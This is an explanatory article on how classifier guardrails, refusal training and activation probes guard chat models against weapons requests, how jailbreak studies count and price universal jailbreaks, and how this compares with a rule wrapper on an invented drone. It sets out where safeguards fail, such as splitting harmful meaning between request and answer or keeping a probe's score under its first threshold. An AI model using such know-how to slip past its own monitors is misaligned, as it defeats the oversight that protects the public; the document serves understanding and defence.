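# What language-model guardrails teach about rule wrappers for military AI

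## What are guardrails, and what is a rule wrapper?

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a language model from giving harmful output. Language models are programs that have learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue a text one small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on them. These models learn some things that their developers do not want to share with everyone, such as information that would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore train the model to decline certain requests, and usually add separate programs that check its input and output.

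A rule wrapper does a comparable job for a machine that acts. It is a set of explicit rules, outside a learned component, that permit or veto the actions the component proposes. People write these rules, and other people can read them. A learned component, by contrast, gets its behaviour from training on data. In a military system it might be an object recogniser, which finds and labels vehicles in camera images. Nobody wrote down how the recogniser tells a tank from a tractor, so nobody can confirm by reading its code that it always will.

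Guardrails and rule wrappers both raise the question of whether a rule outside a learned model can constrain it. There is public evidence about guardrails because developers have paid outsiders to attack them and, since 2025, have published the results.

### One request through a guarded model

Suppose a user pastes a program's source code into a chat assistant and asks for a list of the code's security holes and a second program that breaks in through one of them. People who defend software make such lists routinely. The break-in program could help a defender or an attacker, and the assistant can't tell from the request which one it would help.

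The first check is the input classifier, a separate model that reads the request and gives it a score estimating how likely it is to be harmful. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system blocks any request that scores above it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design developed at Anthropic in which the input classifier receives the whole input at once. That input can include much more than the user typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* tells users of its Fable 5 and 5.1 models that the checks also cover stored memory, files, web search results and material from connected services. A comment that another programmer left in the pasted code years ago could therefore trigger a block.

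If the input classifier blocks the request, the main model never answers it. The developer chooses what the user sees instead. Most popular chatbots show a canned apology, according to Google's guidance for developers. Anthropic sends the blocked request to a less capable model, tells the user about the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. If the user has turned this switching off, the conversation pauses and the user can edit the message.

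If the request passes, it reaches the main model, which has had refusal training, meaning it has been trained to decline certain requests itself. A refusal is text produced by the same learned parameters as every other answer, so there is no separate score and no threshold to set. The model might list the security holes and decline to write the break-in program. Developers can also train in more than one boundary between what the model answers and what it refuses. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refuses a broader range of risky requests from accounts the company has assessed as higher risk.

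A refusal by the model and a block by a classifier are different events, but they can look alike from outside. Anthropic's API reports both as a "refusal", and only another field shows which classifier made the block. Anyone who tests a guarded model by counting refusals may be combining the two.

The output classifier then checks the answer while the model is still writing it. Models write in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. After each token, the output classifier of Sharma and colleagues estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes the threshold. By then the user has seen the beginning. In the example, the list of holes might arrive whole and the break-in program might stop after a few lines. Newer designs rearrange these parts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026)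 describes a system with an exchange classifier, which assesses an answer together with the conversation that led to it, and a probe, a small classifier that needs little computation and reads the language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes to produce each token.

The last step happens after the conversation is over, when developers use software and staff to search their records for patterns across many conversations. Requests to break into forty programs that belong to forty companies don't look like a defender's work, though any one of them might. The answers have already gone out, so developers can only act against the account and fix the guardrail. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, Anthropic proposed to watch for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, investigate them, and update a classifier if they had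 found a hole in it.

Developers stack these measures because they expect each one to fail some of the time. They call this defence in depth. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) uses the term for safeguards that developers combine across training, deployment and later monitoring.

### Two kinds of error

A classifier can mistakenly block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). The invented figures below show how one classifier handles 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests at two thresholds.

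| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, let through (false negatives) | Harmless, blocked (false positives) | Harmless, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 | 10 | 2 | 98 |
| Strict | 98 | 2 | 15 | 85 |

Between the two rows, the developer changed only the threshold, not the classifier itself. The change blocked eight more harmful requests but also thirteen more harmless ones. A better classifier would reduce the errors in both columns, but building one requires new training.

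The table has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, which makes it easy to read but quite unlike real traffic. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests contain 100 harmful ones. The strict setting would block 98 of those, along with roughly 150,000 harmless requests. A false positive rate that looks tolerable in a small test can make a product unusable, so developers measure it on real conversations.

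Some false positives are deliberate. A safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that a developer sets a classifier to block so that it also catches harmful requests that look slightly more innocent than usual. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this practice for requests about computer security, which are blocked unless they look very clearly safe.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

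A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its guardrails should block. The US standards institute NIST classes jailbreaking as misuse, meaning deliberately getting around the technical restrictions that a system's owner has put on its use. The user carries out a jailbreak, whereas in a related attack called prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, and makes the model act against the user's interests.

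Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as minor if it reaches only into the safety margin or into ambiguous requests just beyond it, and as narrow if it unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are reusable and work on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues explain that a person without expertise who wanted to build such a weapon would need help with many separate steps and could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak would be of little use to that person unless it reliably brought out detailed answers at every step, which would in effect turn the guarded model into an unguarded one.

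How many requests count as "most" depends on the study. Anthropic announced the results of a two-month bug bounty, a contest with cash prizes for successful attackers, in February 2025. To count as universal there, a jailbreak had to get detailed answers to all ten test questions. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), required success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A jailbreak that works on 80 requests out of 100 is universal by FAR.AI's standard but not by Anthropic's, so a count of universal jailbreaks means little unless the threshold is given.

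The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful output. It measures the whole guarded system, so a harmful request that gets past the input classifier does not count as a success if the model then refuses. The rate also depends on what the testers accept as a success, because a model can answer a dangerous question vaguely or wrongly. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, uses software to grade every response from 0 to 1 on how fully it complies, how well it addresses the request, and what fraction of a list of harmful details it contains. An attempt succeeds only if the response scores at least 0.75 on each of the first two and at least 0.5 on the third. The third threshold is lower because the list contains more details than a useful answer would need.

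The rate also depends on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. Many tests run a fixed list of prompts, often ones that worked on earlier models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that a fair test requires an adaptive attacker, who should also have ample computing power. They follow the practice in computer security, where evaluators assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Timm and colleagues call an attack adaptive if it tries a prompt on the live model and revises the prompt based on the result. By their definition, a script that always sends the same second message is still a fixed attack.

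If a fixed test finds that 2% of attempts succeed, someone who can make 50 independent attempts has a chance of $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better than that. A guardrail that locks the account after five blocks would lower that attacker's chances.

### A rule wrapper on an invented drone

Picture a drone that patrols a stretch of front line and carries one small munition. Its camera feeds an object recogniser, which returns a label, a confidence and a position: armoured vehicle, 0.93, and a pair of coordinates. Planning software turns this into a proposal to strike the vehicle now. Between the proposal and the mechanism that releases the munition sits the wrapper. Its rule has five conditions, each of them one testable clause:

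- **Area:** the target's position lies inside a zone that the commander drew on a map before the flight.
- **Time:** the clock reads between 04:00 and 10:00.
- **Target class:** the recogniser's label is on the list of permitted classes, which here contains only "armoured vehicle".
- **Protected sites:** the position is at least 500 metres from every hospital, school and waterworks on a stored list.
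- **Human approval:** an operator has approved this particular target within the last 60 seconds.

The wrapper permits the strike only if all five hold:

$$\text{permit} = \text{area} \land \text{time} \land \text{class} \land \text{sites} \land \text{approval}$$

One failed condition is enough for a veto. The designers also have to decide what happens when a condition can't be checked, for instance because jamming has cut off the satellite signal and the drone can no longer determine its position. On this drone, a condition that can't be checked counts as failed.

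At 09:40 the recogniser reports an armoured vehicle inside the zone, and the operator approves the strike. The vehicle is 320 metres from a clinic on the list. The wrapper vetoes the strike, records which condition failed and leaves the drone circling. If the clinic moved away months ago and nobody updated the list, the veto is a false positive, meaning that it blocks an action the commander's orders would have allowed.

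The opposite error can also occur. Suppose the recogniser labels a tractor as an armoured vehicle, and the tractor is in the right zone at the right hour, two kilometres from any listed site. The operator sees the same blurred image with the same label and approves the strike. All five conditions hold, so the wrapper permits it. The wrapper has applied its rule correctly, but while the area and time conditions relied on a positioning receiver and a clock, the class condition relied on the recogniser, which is the component the wrapper is meant to restrain.

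### Binding a model from outside

A rule can bind a learned component only if everything the component does to the outside world must first be checked against the rule. The drone must therefore be wired so that the planning software can release the munition only through the wrapper. An output classifier similarly sits between the model and the user's screen. Refusal training does not, because it is part of the model, and a prompt that shifts the model's behaviour can shift its refusals too.

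A guardrail can be outside the model without being explicit. Input and output classifiers are separate from the language model, but they are also learned, and they have blind spots that nobody wrote or can look up. The drone's wrapper is both outside the model and explicit, except where one of its conditions depends on the recogniser's output.

The first difference between the two kinds of guard is that a guardrail on a chat assistant checks text, while a wrapper checks actions. How harmful a text is depends on its meaning and on what a reader does with it, and the same meaning can be worded in endless ways. A proposed strike arrives as a handful of values (a place, a time, a label, an approval), and a rule can compare each with a limit.

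The contrast is less clear for language models that work as agents, which run programs and change files as well as writing text. For Astra, OpenAI uses classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task midway. In some of its products, the user may then have to review the action before the work continues. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this monitoring extends to all customer work in which the model uses tools. These guardrails judge actions and can require human approval, much as the drone's rule does, but they use learned classifiers instead of five written conditions.

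## How do the strongest classifier guardrails work?

The two papers on Constitutional Classifiers describe how Anthropic guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version checks the request and the answer separately, while the 2026 version checks them together and uses far less compute.

Sharma and colleagues count Llama Guard among the predecessors of their classifiers. Meta released Llama Guard in 2023 as a downloadable language model that checks both the requests to a chat assistant and its answers, and a 2024 version could also check images. Sharma and colleagues first tried instructing a general-purpose model to act as a classifier, then switched to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned classifier can be cheaper to run, and its developers can repair a weakness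 by adding training examples of it.

### From written rules to a learned classifier

The process starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not provide. In Anthropic's example, Claude may give recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The rules on chemical weapons forbid help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. A second list covers harmless subjects, such as common medicines, school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking, because a classifier could otherwise learn to block anything that mentions a chemical.

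A classifier learns from labelled examples, which the developers have a language model write. Sharma and colleagues used a model without refusal training, since one trained to refuse would be a poor source of harmful examples. It wrote requests for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers then used software to create more examples by translating the existing ones, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They added harmless requests from contractors and fine-tuned two language models on the result, one to check requests and one to check answers.

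When a user later sends a request, the input classifier scores it using learned parameters, without looking up any rule in the constitution. The score can be wrong even if the rule was clear. If Anthropic rewrites a rule, the change reaches users only after it has generated new examples and retrained the classifier. By contrast, the commander of the hypothetical drone can redraw the permitted zone before a flight, and the wrapper will apply the new zone exactly.

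The output classifier has to act on an incomplete answer, although the labels in its training data describe complete ones. Sharma and colleagues therefore train it to predict the final label from every possible beginning of the answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

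Here $y$ is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$ is the classifier's estimate, after the first $T'$ tokens, of the probability that the answer is harmful. The penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ grows as this estimate moves away from the label. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ continues to train the classifier to predict text, which stabilizes training, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

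In use, a single high score ends the answer, even if later tokens would have looked innocent. To match this, the researchers gradually replace each token's score with the highest score so far during training. They also found that in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts, the system blocked the answer only after the answer had revealed something harmful.

### What the 2025 tests found

Anthropic tested two versions of this design, and summaries often mix up their results. People spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype. The figures for compute and refusals come from a later version that those people did not attack.

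Anthropic invited 405 people to its two-month bug bounty on the prototype, and about 183 actively participated. It told them how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so they report "over 3,000". Software compared each answer with an unguarded model's and counted the jailbreak as successful on that question if the answer scored at least half as high for detail. Of the 113 reports submitted, nine succeeded on more than six questions and none succeeded on all ten.

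The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product. A guard that strict ought to stop many attacks, so its record is weak evidence of what a usable guard would stop.

One report looked at first like a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after each flag. Cunningham and colleagues later found a similar problem and concluded that reliable infrastructure is itself a security requirement. A rule wrapper on a weapon also depends on reliable infrastructure, because a veto has no effect if it reaches the release mechanism too late.

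Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts with parts of the defence removed:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No refusal training, no classifiers | about 16% |
| Refusal training only | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The top row is low for an undefended model, probably because attackers had reworded the questions so heavily to get past the classifiers that even without them the model often failed to give the forbidden answer.

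The later version used smaller classifiers, better training data and a longer list of harmless subjects, and it guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 synthetic attacks, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. An answer counted as a success if it covered at least a quarter of the points in an unguarded model's answers, including at least two harmful ones, which was a lower standard than in the bug bounty. Some of the attacks used techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data, but all of them were fixed prompts.

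On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which is too few to distinguish from chance. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, as one would expect from a classifier for chemical weapons. Running the classifiers required 23.7% more computation.

In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried. The 339 who got past the first question spent about 3,700 hours between them. Four participants cleared all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

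Two features of the challenge helped the attackers. They learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real weapon-builder would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have retrained them after the first success. However, the four winners were working for prizes of tens of thousands of dollars at most, and a state or a well-funded group could work for more than 50 hours.

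Anthropic put classifiers of this kind into production in May 2025. They were smaller than the ones in the public challenge and tuned to produce fewer false positives, so the company warned that they might also be less robust. It expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. It therefore expected the classifiers to fail intermittently and then be repaired, which suits a system whose operator can watch the traffic and retrain the classifiers within days.

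### Checking the answer together with the question

Suppose a model's entire answer is "Mix the second with the fourth and keep it warm for an hour." This is baking advice if the user asked about bread, but it could be an instruction for making a poison if the user listed other ingredients. The 2025 output classifier can't distinguish these cases because it receives only the answer. The input classifier receives the list of ingredients but not the answer.

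Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this gap with requests whose purpose became clear only in the answer, or by getting answers whose meaning depended on the request. Two such attacks also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other, so an attacker would often have received wrong or muddled instructions. The difference between the two scores worried the researchers because it suggested that someone could find a third attack that reduced the model's performance less.

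Their remedy was the exchange classifier. It first assesses the request alone, as the old input classifier did. While the model writes its answer, the classifier scores the text in small batches of tokens, using the whole conversation each time. The researchers needed no new training method. They had their standard input classifier read the answer as well.

They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. One of those two got answers to all eight questions, after 100 hours of work. Four attacks did this against the old design, after 27 hours on average.

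The improvement made the guard 50% more expensive to run, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

### A cheap check first

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running an expensive classifier on all of them wastes money. Cunningham and colleagues arranged two classifiers in a cascade, in which a small one screens every exchange and a larger one examines only those the small one flags. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users because its flags do not block anything.

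Call the cost of running the large classifier on all traffic 1. The small one cost about a third as much and passed on roughly 10% of traffic:

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The cascade therefore used 43% as much compute as the large classifier alone. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so any large further saving had to come from a first check that used less compute.

The researchers found one inside the guarded model, which normally discards its activations once it has produced a token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

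$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the weights $W$ and the constant $b$ come from training, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probe takes little extra computation because the guarded model has already computed the activations. In one example from the paper, a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

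Such a simple probe needed two adjustments to work well. The first is to average its scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word does not get a whole answer flagged as harmful. The second is needed because an answer that begins harmlessly and turns harmful later is labelled "harmful" from the first token, which would teach the probe to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful. A harmless opening then counts for little, but a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation is heavily penalized.

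On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the best probe let through about 1.4%, nearly as few as the separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests. A probe must also be fitted to one particular model's activations, and only someone with access to those activations can run it.

The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. That may be right, but the 7,000 exchanges can't establish it, because the people who wrote those prompts were not attacking this probe.

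### How the final system decides

In the 2026 production system the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is a logit, the raw score before $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. A positive logit means harm is more likely than not. Suppose the probe gives 2.0 and the classifier gives −1.0. The combined score is $1.10 - 0.45 = 0.65$, and the system blocks the answer only if this score is above its final threshold.

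On the drone, one failed condition is enough for a veto, but here a low score from one classifier can outweigh a high score from the other. This reduces false positives, but it also means that an attack may need to fool only one classifier. The first threshold matters even more, because the second classifier never receives the exchange if an attack keeps the probe's score below that threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, in what engineers call a shadow deployment, where a new system makes decisions that the developer records for evaluation. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. With the probe itself close to free, the cost is

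$$0 + 0.055 \times 1 = 0.055$$

The second stage thus uses 5.5% of the compute it would need to run on everything, a reduction of about 18 times. The earlier cascade's figure was 0.43, so the new one uses about one-eighth as much compute, which matches the paper's figure. The earlier cascade already used 5.4 times less compute than the first exchange classifier, partly because of newer models and better software. Multiplying 5.4 by 8 gives the roughly 40-fold reduction the paper reports.

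The 40-fold reduction is relative to the design that used the most computation, and the reduction from the 2025 design is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the remaining computation is roughly 1% of what Claude Opus 4 uses. Nearly all of it comes from the second stage, so it rises with the share of traffic that the probe passes on. Guarding a customer whose staff ask mostly about biology would probably take more computation than guarding the average user.

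| Design | Relative cost | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate of 0.05% is 500 refusals per million requests. Anthropic's announcement calls this an 87% drop from the original system, but the 2025 figure it uses for comparison, 0.38 percentage points, was the increase over an unguarded model in a small sample of conversations. In the table, where all the designs are measured the same way, the refusal rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, and its rate covers only the weapons classifiers. Anthropic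 has accepted more false positives for computer security, where SecurityBrief UK reported that Fable 5 has a wider safety margin than earlier models.

The last row does not prove much by itself, because the counts of vulnerabilities are small. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, where the old design's rate would have produced three or four. If vulnerabilities turn up at random, chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time at that rate. The three newer designs all judge the exchange as a whole, and together they yielded 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, where the old rate would have produced about 19. This is fairly good evidence for exchange classifiers over separate ones, but the data can't rank the three newer designs by robustness.

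The campaigns also tested different guarded models. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced half the questions, raised the top reward and gave testers sample questions with their marking schemes. Those changes should have helped the attackers, which counts in favour of the later designs.

### What "no universal jailbreak" means

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak. To qualify, a single attack strategy had to get answers to all eight questions, and each answer had to score at least half as high as an unguarded model's when graded against a list of expected details.

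An attack that answered seven questions would not have met this test, though it would be universal by FAR.AI's standard, which requires answers to more than three quarters of the questions. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find and yielded answers to more than five questions. The vulnerability count excludes attacks that answered five or fewer, even if they gave one complete and accurate answer to a dangerous question. Testers also had less reason to look for such attacks, because Anthropic had cut the rewards for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions and raised them for universal ones.

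Anthropic ran these tests, chose the questions, paid the attackers and built the grader, and everyone who wrote the 2026 paper worked there. Outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, have also attacked various versions. The bounty counts can miss what determined experts achieve. For the two-stage cascade, the bounty produced no jailbreak that answered every question in the detail an unguarded model would give, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

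Sharma and colleagues put rough numbers on their argument that universal jailbreaks matter most because a weapon takes many steps to build. In their calculation, every step must succeed. With an unguarded model, they assume, a novice completes each step with a probability of 95%. For the guarded prototype, they take the results of their most successful attacker, who would get a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise. They assume that a half-detailed answer leads to success half the time:

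$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from $0.95^{50}$, about 8%, to $0.77^{50}$, about two in a million. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the novice can't notice a mistake and ask again, so the real protection is probably smaller. For a single-step task, the chance of success falls only from 95% to 77%. A guard can therefore be a serious obstacle to a long project but a minor one to someone who needs a single answer.

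In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic accepts that its safeguards protect less well against threats that require only a little guidance, but argues that these are less likely than threats that involve long projects.

Since June 2026 the company has also had Claude assess its own conversations. After each answer, software adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm was possible and how urgently a person should review it. Like other checks made after the answer has gone out, this one cannot stop the first leak. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false positives. A false positive does little harm here, because a flag only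 marks a conversation for possible review. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it does not account for harmful conversations that both missed.

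## How often do guarded language models give way under attack?

How often a guarded model gives way depends mainly on which company made it. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies. Its random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Until then developers had mostly compared each model with its own predecessor, so outsiders could learn little about how one company's guardrails compared with another's.

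### The same attacks on four models

Timm and colleagues compiled 67 jailbreaking techniques, most adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. Attackers usually combine several techniques, and these 67 allow more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers tested 1,500 of these combinations. Software drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced attacker picked the other 500. Every attack was fixed, or "static" in the researchers' terms.

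The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests were for technical information with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half were simpler and had an obviously harmful purpose. A jailbreak that worked on only one kind could not reach the 75% threshold.

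Trying every combination on every request would have taken more than two million conversations across the four models, so the researchers filtered the combinations in stages. They first tried each one on eight requests per domain and dropped it for that domain unless it worked on at least four. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, they tested these on all 72 requests in the domain and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54.

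| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Requests answered without any jailbreak, out of 360 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the last row, the researchers sent each unmodified request ten times and counted the request if the model gave a harmful answer at least once. Seven of the 15 requests that Grok 4.5 answered were about radiological and nuclear weapons.

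The expert had the same 67 techniques as the random search but combined them far more effectively. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's attacks did best in nearly the same domains as the random ones, so the expert did not uncover new kinds of weakness.

Biology was the exception for both weaker systems, because random search found no universal jailbreak there. Both systems blocked more than 80% of the plain biology requests before the model began to answer, but they passed every plain request about explosives or cyberattacks to the model. A filter that covers only some domains would produce this pattern. But filtering can't fully explain why a system resists jailbreaks, because GPT-5.6 Sol received nearly all the plain chemistry requests unfiltered and still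 yielded no universal jailbreak in chemistry.

New versions of a model are not always stronger in every domain. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI spent an average of $58 on random search for each universal jailbreak it found for Grok 4.5, and $278 for each one it found for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These averages imply total spending of about $3,700 to find 63 jailbreaks for Grok and about $5,000 to find 18 for Gemini. Gemini's average was almost five times as high mostly because the search found fewer jailbreaks, and partly because testing Gemini cost more.

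The $58 buys a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says it buys an attack that worked in every domain tested, but that does not fit the result for biology. The announcement puts the cost for Grok's weakest domain, cyberattacks, at $24.

An average over dozens of jailbreaks may not be what a criminal would pay, since a criminal needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who goes through the combinations in random order and stops at the first success. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests. If at least half of them work, the attacker goes on to 103 requests in all, enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. The expected cost is then

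$$\text{price per query} \times \text{queries per combination} \times \text{combinations tried} \times \text{redundancy}$$

The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful combinations are all different, and it rises if many of them are variants of one idea. Someone searching at random is less likely to find a success when the successes are clustered together than when the same number are spread out. Screening lowers the second factor, because most combinations fail after eight queries instead of 103.

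| Estimate | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per jailbreak found | $58 | $278 | none found |
| Modelled cost of the first jailbreak in one domain, with screening | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 | over $14,200 |
| The same, without screening | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 | over $14,200 |

The ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology. The language models rank in the same order in every row, and that order held when the researchers varied the assumptions of their cost model. The dollar amounts are much less stable. By simple division, cyberattacks were the cheapest domain to break in Grok, at $24. In the cost model they were the most expensive of Grok's four breakable domains, at $206, perhaps because many of the successful attacks resembled one another.

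These estimates cover only the price of queries for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They exclude the attacker's time and any accounts the developer closes during the attack.

The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. Timm and colleagues use it when nobody has found a universal jailbreak, because their formula would then give an infinite cost. They are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, their modelled attacker would have to spend at least this much to find it. They use the same figure for every domain where no universal jailbreak has been found, including biology for Grok 4.5, so it reflects how far the researchers searched more than how strong each guardrail is.

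Developers can search much further. OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 graphics-processor hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Even at an assumed dollar an hour, that would cost about 50 times FAR.AI's bound.

### What zero failures prove

The bound rests on a standard calculation for tests in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose that a share $p$ of all random combinations are universal jailbreaks for a certain model. The chance that 1,000 random draws include none of them is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This chance falls to 5% when

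$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

FAR.AI's test supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that fewer than about 0.3% of random combinations are universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, and the same is true for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the share were larger, the chance of finding no universal jailbreaks in the test would be less than one in twenty. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit.

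A share of 0.3% would still mean 300,000 jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. If the true share were just under the bound, someone who drew another 1,000 combinations would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one jailbreak.

The bound also holds only for attacks drawn in the same way. Judging by the random attacks alone, about 6% of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 should have succeeded, but 77% did. None of the expert's 500 attacks succeeded on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol either, which is reassuring. But one person chose them all, spread them evenly over the basic types of attack, and did not tailor them to any model. A different expert might choose more effective attacks.

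FAR.AI's zeros do not rule out single harmful answers, because its first stage dropped even combinations that worked on three requests out of eight. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported a much bleaker result the same month. Researchers at Cisco, which makes network equipment and security software, got information about biological weapons out of major chatbots within five turns of conversation. Their success rate reached 88%, and no model resisted completely. The two findings are compatible, because a model can answer some harmful requests even if no jailbreak works on three quarters of them.

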